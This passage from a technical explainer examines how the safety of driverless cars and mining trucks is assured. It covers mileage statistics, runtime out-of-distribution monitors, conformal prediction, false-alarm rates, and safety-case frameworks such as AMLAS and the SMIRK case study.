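The middle row, calculated from the same formula, is close to RAND's 275 million. The top row's mileage is much lower because the assessor was already 90% confident before the first mile, and the driving only raises this to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. That argument is harder to apply to Waymo's cars, because their onboard check of each trajectory is itself AI-based.

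By the same theorem, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst-case prior now places the good vehicle at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. A vehicle that safe would almost never be involved in a death, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is the bad one. If the assessor could justify a floor equal to the engineering goal, about 500 million miles would be enough. The required distance after a death therefore depends heavily on the floor, which has no effect on the death-free cases in the table.

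Missing detail in the record is another weakness. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If its log counts failures without separating false positives from false negatives, the assessor can be overconfident even when trying to use the data cautiously. To separate them after the monitor has braked, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, since a safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary.

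### After a software update or a move

A retrained network or a new city may have a different accident rate, so old miles count only to the extent that they help predict the new rate. Zhao and colleagues represent this with one more number, the probability that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old. The table shows how many more death-free miles the new version or city would need to support the same claim, after 69 million on the old version. The last column assumes 50 million miles a quarter, roughly Waymo's recent pace.

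| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

If we are less than fully confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the worst case is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not. More accident-free miles on the old version hardly help, because we would expect them in that case too. At 80% confidence, starting with 271 million old miles instead of 69 million would still leave about 160 million to drive. A developer that releases a new version every few months might never finish driving them.

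The 170 million is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start, because the old version had a 90% prior probability of meeting the engineering goal, while the new one has only an 80% probability of being no worse than the old. If the developer can justify the 90% directly for the new version by repeating the verification, it can start again from that figure.

Waymo pools data from all its software versions. It replies to critics that recent miles make up most of the total and that smaller groups would have less statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of the service, but it could hide a bad update. Counting injury crashes allows a faster check. In 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes and Waymo, at its current rate, about 34, so a version no better than human drivers would be detectable within weeks. People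 would already have been hurt by then, which is a reason to release a new version to a few vehicles first. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of such a rollout to the confidence gained so far.

### The record of driverless haul trucks

Komatsu's driverless trucks have moved 11.5 billion tonnes. At 290 tonnes a load, that is about 40 million loads, or about 20 million truck-hours if a round trip takes half an hour. These conversions are rough because trucks and routes differ. Unlike Waymo's release, the tonnage figure comes without a matching count of injuries or a benchmark of staffed trucks on the same roads.

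The mine in the earlier example tolerates one collision with a person per 10 million truck-hours. It would need 30 million collision-free truck-hours to show with 95% confidence that its trucks meet that limit. Those hours would also have to come from comparable sites, because a truck on a long, closed haul road has few opportunities to hit anyone.

The evidence about perception is weaker. At that mine, only the detector can prevent a collision in one case per 100,000 truck-hours, so 20 million truck-hours would include 200 such cases. Even if the detector prevented a collision in all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 3 / 200, or 1.5%, which is above the mine's target of at most 1%.

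Frequent, less serious failures are much easier to measure. Zhao and colleagues note that industrial vehicles in restricted areas may have less demanding targets. They calculate that, given strong prior evidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles could support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles. A mine could use this approach to assess how often its vehicles stop needlessly. To assess safety around people on foot, it would learn more by counting encounters with them than by totalling tonnes hauled or hours operated.

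## Recognising unfamiliar conditions during operation

Accident-free miles are evidence of safety only in conditions like those the fleet drove in, so a driverless vehicle needs a way to detect that conditions have changed. Developers use monitors that measure something related to the risk of error, because the vehicle cannot count the objects it misses when nobody labels the scene as it drives.

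| Monitor | What goes in | What it computes | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | rain, visibility, light, speed, map position | comparison with the written limits | a value crosses its limit |
| Uncertainty estimate | the network's outputs | how unsure the network is of its answer | uncertainty exceeds a threshold |
| Out-of-distribution detector | sensor data or the network's internal features | how far the input lies from the training data | distance exceeds a threshold |

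A vehicle needs more than one of these monitors. For example, a person carrying a sheet of plywood in clear daylight breaks none of the written limits of the operational design domain (ODD), so the ODD monitor raises no alert. Only the other two might flag the scene.

### Checking the written limits

An ODD monitor might require at least 100 metres of visibility and a position inside the approved map area. To prevent rapid switching between stopping and resuming, developers can set a stricter limit for resuming, such as 150 metres of visibility.

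Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derived limits for an automated valet parking system by tracing a collision with a pedestrian back to the conditions that make it more likely. They divided fog into five classes, the worst with visibility under 60 metres, and classed rain above 0.77 centimetres per hour as heavy. They then refined the limits with a decision tree, which learned if-then rules from simulated runs. Engineers have to review such results because the rules can contradict each other. At 60 km/h in light rain, one published rule can place the vehicle inside the ODD while another places it outside.

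During operation, the system feeds current measurements into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The network combines these measurements with evidence about the training data, the detector's robustness and the tests to estimate the probability that the detector is working correctly, and gives a variance for that estimate. A vehicle could use this output to slow down gradually as confidence falls, instead of waiting for a value to cross a limit.

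Conditions are often hard to measure. A rain sensor on the roof cannot detect a dust cloud 40 metres ahead, and Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) report in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that their camera-based weather estimators did not isolate fog. A learned weather classifier would also need its own assurance. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural detectors from their method for deriving an ODD from recorded data because such a detector would itself need an ODD.

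### Confidence scores and ensembles

The cheapest measure of uncertainty is the score that the network already produces. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and commonly converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The confidence is the largest p_k. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for truck, car and person give a confidence of 94% in "truck". The three probabilities add up to 100% even if the object is a fallen rock. Only differences between the raw scores affect the confidence, so 14, 11 and 10 also give 94%. The energy score, −log Σ exp(z_j), also depends on the raw scores' overall size, which is often lower for unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores in which none was best on every dataset and network, though plain softmax confidence did best overall.

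An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. Their disagreement is

disagreement = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

H measures how evenly a network spreads its probability. If two networks both give 50% to "rock" and 50% to "shadow", the disagreement is 0, because the uncertainty comes from the image itself. If one gives 99% to "rock" and the other gives 99% to "shadow", the disagreement is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. The average probabilities are 50% in both cases, so averaged confidence alone can't distinguish them.

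Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant, takes less computation to train because it uses only one network, but it must run that network several times per frame, with different parts randomly switched off each time. Hodge and colleagues consider both approximations insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation. The five networks can also share an error, as redundant sensors can.

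All of these scores describe objects that the network has reported. If the network misses a person, it produces no box for them, and so no low confidence score that could raise an alarm.

### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors often use the network's internal features, the list of numbers f(x) that it computes from an image x before giving its answer. The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the training data:

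d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. With many features, the calculation uses the covariance to account for how they vary together. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to, say, the fifth-closest training image, which works better when the training data form several separate clusters.

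Reconstruction methods use a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild each image. Developers train it on familiar images and use the error ‖x − x̂‖² between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂ as the alarm score. The autoencoder should distort an unfamiliar machine, which gives a high score. However, a plain grey image of dense fog may be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no fog.

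Developers set the alarm threshold using ordinary recordings, often so that a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would trigger the alarm. The distance measures novelty, which may be unrelated to safety. A new billboard can produce a large distance, while a person in dark clothes barely changes the features extracted from a familiar street.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into an interval with a stated probability of containing the right answer. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, use the split version, which works as follows for a predicted distance ŷ:

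1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Compute the error |y − ŷ| for each.
3. Choose the permitted failure rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Report ŷ ± q for each new object.

The guarantee is

P(y lies within ŷ ± q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th-smallest error. If q is 1.2 metres, the interval for a person detected at 40 metres runs from 38.8 to 41.2 metres. When the new error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The argument holds even for a poor network, but its intervals are wide.

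Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose nine-tenths of a mine's calibration data come from clear air and one-tenth from dust. The intervals contain the true distance 95% of the time in clear air and 45% of the time in dust. Average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which is the target level, but coverage during a work shift spent entirely in dust is only 45%.

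A shift towards easier cases raises coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated trajectory forecasts on nuScenes traffic slower than 5 metres per second and tested them on faster traffic. Coverage rose from 89.7% to 99.8% because faster vehicles tended to follow straighter paths. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness, but the result does not show how the method handles shifts towards harder cases. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varied the mix of 26 image domains and found that standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixes.

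Applying the method to whole boxes weakens the guarantee further. Ries and colleagues allow a 10% failure rate for each of a box's four coordinates, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the complete box. Measured coverage was 69–75% on three driving datasets. One of these, CODA, was new to the detector, but they recalibrated on labelled examples from CODA. Their result therefore supports recalibrating in a new place, but doesn't show that an old calibration would work there. The intervals also apply only to objects that the detector found.

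Conformal risk control can include missed objects. Taylor and colleagues use it to choose the highest confidence threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × average share of objects missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ permitted share

With 100 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the average miss rate measured on those images must be at most 19.2%. Work still in progress applied this method to YOLOv8x, a standard camera detector. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, far too many for a planner to brake for.

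A looser bound still holds under distribution shift. It adds a penalty to the permitted miss rate, and the penalty grows with the difference between the calibration and operating distributions. Nobody knows this difference during operation, and if day and night images hardly overlap, the bound can exceed 100% and so place no limit on the miss rate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar driving segments and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes the false-positive rate at 95% detection as a common benchmark measure. An uninformative detector would score about 95% on this measure, so 5% is a good result.

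If one segment in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then 100,000 segments include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary ones, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 0.1% of ordinary segments. Even a correct alarm means only that the segment is unfamiliar, and the network may still have handled it well.

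With ten-second segments, a vehicle would get about 18 false alarms an hour and one genuine alarm roughly every three hours. A taxi that stopped for each alarm would obstruct traffic and risk rear-end collisions. If taxis asked for remote help instead, a fleet of 1,000 would make 18,000 needless requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, answering them would keep 150 people busy.

A haul truck can usually stop more safely than a road vehicle because the mine controls the traffic around it. But if each stop lasts a minute, the truck loses 18 minutes of every hour and delays the trucks behind it. Unfamiliar segments may be more common in a changing pit, which would make the same monitor more useful. If one segment in 20 were unfamiliar, half of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

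Whether a 1.9% chance that an alarm is right justifies a response depends on how disruptive or dangerous the response is. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for keeping or discarding detections that also suits alarms. Under this rule, the system responds if the probability that the alarm is right is at least 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. A probability of 1.9% meets this threshold only if λ is at least 53. That many false alarms could be acceptable if the vehicle only eases off the accelerator, but probably not if it stops in a motorway lane.

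Waiting for two flagged segments in a row would raise the share of correct alarms to 27%, if errors in successive segments were independent and the unfamiliar condition lasted through both. However, false alarms often persist because their causes, such as a low sun or a wet road, persist. Waiting for the second segment also takes another ten seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 139 metres.

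*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treat this as a problem of detecting a change in a sequence. The vehicle predicts where other road users will be, observes where they went, and monitors the errors. A standard way to accumulate the evidence is

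S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here e_t is the latest error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and g is the distribution expected after a change. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t crosses a threshold. A higher threshold increases the average time between false alarms but also the delay in detecting a real change. The method needs no labels, but it cannot compute an error for a pedestrian the detector never reported.

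Alarm rates can change with location. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a check on planned manoeuvres and counted two false triggers in 5.9 minutes of ordinary urban driving, or 0.34 a minute. On unfamiliar highway recordings, the same configuration produced 60 in eight minutes, or 7.5 a minute. Two triggers are too few for a reliable rate, and the recordings had different sampling rates, but the increase is large enough to justify retesting a monitor in each new area.

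### Failures without an alarm

A detector can miss a person in a scene that looks ordinary. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could identify photographs in which a YOLOv8 detector had missed someone. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) ran similar tests on driving data, using the VAD planner and a network that draws lane maps.

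The table gives the probability that a monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Failure to recognise | Monitors that measure novelty | Best monitor trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person in a photograph | 0.53–0.54 | 0.93 |
| Planner leaves the human path or adds a collision | 0.50–0.53 | 0.90 |
| Inaccurate lane map | 0.64–0.73 | 0.83 |

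Novelty was useful for detecting errors in lane maps but almost useless for detecting missed people and planning failures. The test images mostly resembled the training data, so the failures came from familiar scenes that the network handled badly. The absence of a novelty alarm is therefore poor evidence that the network has found everyone, although these results do not rule out using novelty detectors for fog or a new kind of vehicle.

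Monitors trained on labelled failures did much better, and the best one for the planner used only the vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned path, without camera data. Part of this success comes from the definition of failure, which includes any plan that strays more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path, even if the plan is safe. When Advani and colleagues instead defined failure as coming within 1 metre of another road user, the score fell to about 0.70.

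Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor compares the detector's features with those of a general-purpose image network and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. In images that the monitor accepted as safe, the detector found 84.5% of people, compared with 64.3% in all images. In bad weather the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar image styles, including drawings and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of people. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that recall also reaches 85% in new domains.

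Simple rules can catch some failures that novelty scores miss. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks objects over time and flags events such as a nearby pedestrian disappearing from the output without leaving the area. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures in 100 difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. By the zero-failure bound, that second result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 3%, so most alarms in normal service could be false. That rule also cannot flag a pedestrian who never appeared in the output.

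### Slowing, asking for help and stopping

Slowing reduces the distance at which the system has to detect an object. If dust cuts the reliable detection range to d, solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives the highest safe speed:

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

For the loaded haul truck in the earlier example, with a deceleration a of 2 m/s² and a delay t of one second, a range of 25 metres allows a speed of about 29 km/h. At that speed, the truck can stop in time only if the network detects the person at 25 metres. If the network never detects her, slowing still gives her more time to move and reduces the force of a collision, but the truck will not stop by itself.

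A remote operator can help with situations that require understanding, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. An answer might take ten seconds, which is too slow for emergencies, so the vehicle has to be travelling safely or standing still while it waits. In thick fog, the operator may also receive the same grey image that the network could not interpret.

When neither response is enough, the vehicle enters its minimal risk condition, but stopping is not always safe. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane in fog with 50 metres of visibility, and another driver approaches from behind at 100 km/h. With a one-second reaction and firm braking at 6 m/s², that driver needs 92 metres to stop and hits the stationary car at about 80 km/h. Stopping in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance can also be dangerous. In a mine, a truck should not wait beneath an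 unstable wall or inside a blast area, and a truck stopped on a ramp endangers the next one. The mine's control room can at least halt the trucks behind it by radio, but a taxi company cannot halt other people's cars on a public road.

Pulling over to the shoulder avoids some of these dangers but requires the vehicle to find free space with a perception system that may no longer be reliable. The planner can prepare by always having a path to a safe stopping place computed before any alarm. On a motorway, the ODD monitor should also act well before visibility reaches the limit, because a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h that is two minutes from the next exit still has 3.3 kilometres to drive.

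### Networks that change in use

The network could also adapt itself to the new conditions. Fang and colleagues, for example, made small updates to a planner while it processed recordings from Singapore. A vehicle whose network adapts this way is no longer running the approved version. As after any retraining, the old evidence does not automatically apply to the updated network, and after a week every vehicle in a fleet could be running a different version.

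Changing the network's parameters also puts the monitors out of calibration, because engineers computed both the feature mean and covariance and the conformal error limit from the old network's outputs. A threshold chosen to flag 5% of ordinary images may then flag 1% or 20%, even if the weather has stayed the same.

Hodge and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution alarms can trigger retraining of both the network and its detector, and an update to the safety case. If developers retrain offline and test the result before release, they know which version each vehicle is running, but vehicles must keep using the old version until the new one is released.

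Alternatively, the assessor could approve the updating procedure instead of a fixed network. The procedure could limit which parameters may change, replay stored encounters before accepting each update, and restore the approved version if the updated one misses a person. Replaying 1,000 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate below about 0.3% in the conditions they represent. It would provide little evidence about the conditions that prompted the update, because the stored set probably contains few examples of them.

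## The safety case: joining the evidence into one argument

Tests, simulations, driving records and runtime monitors each supply part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe. The safety case states what all this evidence is meant to show and why it is enough.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The reasoning also rests on assumptions, which the evidence does not establish.

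A driverless shuttle might be designed for dry rural roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h. Its developer claims that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians within this ODD. A pedestrian counts as missed if the detector has not reported them by the time they are 30 metres away. The evidence is a report of 300 encounters without a miss. The argument is that, by the zero-failure bound, this result puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer assumes that the encounters were independent, that the people in them resembled those on the shuttle's roads, and that the shuttle runs the tested software version.

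Suppose a reviewer notices that none of the 300 people used a wheelchair. The test report is still accurate, but the argument does not support the claim for wheelchair users. The developer has to run tests that include them or narrow the claim.

### What each road standard contributes

| Standard | What it covers | Example of a problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in electrical and electronic systems | a failing memory chip corrupts the camera image |
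| ISO 21448 | functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | a fault-free detector misses a person in dark clothes |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI components, including their data and training | the training data contain no wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | the case omits what the vehicle does after a collision |

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the first two standards. It requires developers to trace each safety requirement for the network to requirements on its data. If the network meets its requirements in only some conditions, they have to report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark. Mines apply other standards to their machines.

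ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that the driver can hardly prevent harm). The standard combines the ratings in a table, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM ("quality management"), which means that normal quality control is enough to deal with faults.

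Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that developers wrongly treat QM components as harmless. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there, and the car leaves its lane and crashes. Severity, exposure and controllability are each 2, so the total is 6 and the rating is QM. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are above zero.

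The argument is sound, although it rests on one constructed example in which the paper assumes that the remaining risk is too high. The rating depends on a driver who can take over. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability score would rise to 3 and the total to 7, which is level A. Even then, measures against faults would not stop a network from misidentifying the road on working hardware.

The example also shows how easily numerical requirements can conflict. In one illustrative requirement, the network must correctly judge whether the car is inside its ODD at least 99% of the time, with no more than one error in ten hours. At five judgements a second, the network would make 180,000 judgements in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors.

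### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build the part of a safety case that concerns one learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
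| 1. Scoping | vehicle safety requirements; descriptions of the vehicle, component and surroundings | safety requirements for the component | the component meets its safety requirements in the stated surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | the component's safety requirements | measurable requirements for the network, with a review or simulation to validate them | a network that meets these requirements is safe enough for its role |
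| 3. Data | the network's requirements | data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification data | the data are sufficient to train and check the network |
| 4. Learning | development and internal test data | a chosen network, a log of design decisions, internal test results | the developers chose and trained the network appropriately |
| 5. Verification | the network and data unused in development | independent test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs | the network meets its requirements on new inputs |
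| 6. Deployment | the verified network, the vehicle's hardware and a list of assumptions | integration test results and plans for monitoring | the component still meets its safety requirements in the working vehicle |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. Scoping starts from the number of signs the vehicle is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles and the number it will meet. Engineers derive three requirements from these numbers. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

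The second stage replaces all three with one number, an average precision (AP) of at least 0.90. This threshold is too weak, because a detector that finds 90% of signs with no false positives has an AP of 0.90 but misses 10% of signs, twice the permitted share. AMLAS requires developers to justify the threshold, so a careful reviewer should catch this error before training begins.

In the third stage, developers check the data for much the same properties that Hodge and colleagues ask for: relevance, completeness, accuracy (including correct labels) and balance. The verification data need not be balanced, because testers deliberately include many difficult cases. A miss rate measured on this data therefore has to be reweighted to estimate the miss rate in normal operation.

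In the fourth stage, developers log their choices so that others can question them. People who did not develop the network carry out the fifth stage. The sixth stage can reveal problems that the network did not have on the developers' computers. For instance, engineers may store the network's parameters with fewer digits to fit the vehicle's hardware. This can reduce accuracy, so they have to repeat the tests on that hardware.

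### SMIRK, a complete case in simulation

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the software and data along with the safety case. SMIRK assists a driver on rural single-lane roads, in clear daylight and at up to 70 km/h. The road has no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line.

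The system decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds.
2. A detection network, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. An autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes at full force.

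SMIRK therefore does not brake when an image is unfamiliar. This rule is defensible in a car with a driver, who can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract needless emergency braking. In a driverless truck, the same rule would remove the pedestrian's only protection.

Borg and colleagues recorded each of the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. They also recorded 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The data specification requires pedestrians at 10 to 100 metres, labelled boxes at most 10% larger than necessary, and a fair representation of gender and age. They trained the network on three of the figures and used three others, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, only for verification. Engineers from a partner company who had not helped to develop the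 network ran the verification.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

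The detector alone produced too many false positives. The autoencoder fixed this by rejecting all the geometric shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927.

Across the whole verification set, 92% of the additional misses were in images of males, and the construction worker was the only man in the set. His miss rate rose from less than 0.1% to 3.8%, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. SMIRK still met its overall limit of 7%, but a mine, where most people on foot wear work clothes, would need a separate limit for them. SMIRK also keeps ignoring an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, so one mistaken rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

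In the last row of the table, the limit used to judge the results differs from the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more. Borg and colleagues compared the results with a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. With the autoencoder switched on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% that the requirement allows.

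The complete system then drove through 38 scenarios, chosen so that every pair of test conditions appeared at least once. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and never braked in the 13 with shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and SMIRK passed again, bringing the total to 50 runs with pedestrians. Even if these had been random samples of the ODD, 50 runs without a failure to brake would only show that the failure rate is below about 6%.

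### Which assumptions would fail in another region

| Assumption in SMIRK's case | How another region could break it | What the developer would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated figures represent all pedestrians | robes, umbrellas, wheelchairs, work clothes | data, training, autoencoder and verification |
| Green fields and gravel lie beside the road | red soil, buildings, snowbanks | data, training, autoencoder and verification |
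| Daylight is clear and the sensors are clean | fog, dust, polar night | nearly the whole case |
| One pedestrian and no traffic | a city street | the requirements and everything that follows from them |
| Braking can wait until 4 seconds before impact | ice, packed snow, loose gravel | the vehicle's safety requirements |

The last row concerns braking rather than the network. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in 4 seconds. It can stop in about 32 metres with firm braking at 6 m/s², but needs about 95 metres on packed snow, where braking may reach perhaps 2 m/s². On snow, the car would therefore hit a stationary person detected 78 metres ahead, even if the detector worked perfectly in the new region.

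An unfamiliar background could cause a failure that is harder to notice. If the autoencoder rejected every pedestrian standing in front of red soil, SMIRK would never brake for people there. It would also produce no false positives, so it would score perfectly on a test that counted only needless braking.

### The British example for ISO/PAS 8800

SMIRK's evidence comes entirely from simulation. Hawkins (2025) works through an example that uses real photographs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, so the example's similar structure and identical stop-sign requirements do not independently support the method.

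In the example, the vehicle is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images, covering 43 classes of traffic sign, come from Germany. The developers remove the signs that do not apply in Britain. This makes the remaining data more relevant, but British signs that Germany lacks are still missing. A concept shift also remains, because a German "50" sign means 50 km/h and a nearly identical British one means 50 mph, or about 80 km/h.

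Under one data requirement, the dataset must include samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If all were viable, one image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would require 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains. The developers filled one gap, heavy rain, with synthetic images. They also merged rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data, so the network no longer distinguishes those signs.

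The chosen network kept an AP of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. This result supports a claim about real fog only if someone can convert 0.5 into metres of visibility and show that the haze affects the network as real fog does. The second condition is doubtful because Agnihotri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between performance in artificial and real fog.

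Hawkins goes through the process once, ending when the network passes its own tests. SMIRK's case also includes tests of whether the car brakes. A road vehicle would need both real images and tests of the complete system.

### Criticisms and replies

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe.

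Supporters reply that a good case includes the strongest reasons to doubt it, often called defeaters, and answers each one. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect verification data with an "adversarial mindset". SMIRK's independent testers and formal document inspections served the same purpose, but the mismatch between 1% and 3% still appeared in the published paper. Readers can find it there because the case sets out the requirements and the results together. They could not have found it if the developer had published only a statement that SMIRK had passed.

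A second objection is that most safety cases do not indicate how confident a reader should be. Suppose a case depends on ten assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not independent, that chance could be from 50% to 95%. A diagram showing ten well-supported assumptions can therefore look much more convincing than it should.

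Methods such as conservative Bayesian inference can quantify some of this uncertainty, but nobody has a defensible probability for an assumption such as "the data include every kind of pedestrian". Inventing one would only make the case look more precise than it is. For such assumptions, it is more useful to state which observation would prove them wrong and look for it once the vehicle is in service.

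The weakest part of both examples is the claim that the data are complete. SMIRK's data could include every pedestrian type in its ODD only because its developers took the list of types from the simulator's catalogue. That catalogue has no girls, female road workers or wheelchair users. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator particularly limits the value of examples without pedestrians, since a few geometric shapes have to represent everything else on the road. A developer can reasonably claim that the data cover a written list of conditions, but not that the list includes every condition the system will meet in use.

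Lee and colleagues add that traditional safety cases fit AI systems poorly, because developers discover much of an AI system's behaviour only after training. They propose linking claims to live measurements so that a change in the system reopens the affected part of the case. AMLAS also requires monitoring after release. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which the network correctly recognised cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, which clinical use revealed.

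There is still little evidence that AMLAS makes systems safer. Its published applications, which also include sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, show that people can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues list choosing precise metrics, justifying data requirements and monitoring systems in use among the open questions. One direct test would be to plant known errors in several safety cases and compare how many of those errors independent reviewers find with and without the method.

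### Vehicles that take spoken or written instructions

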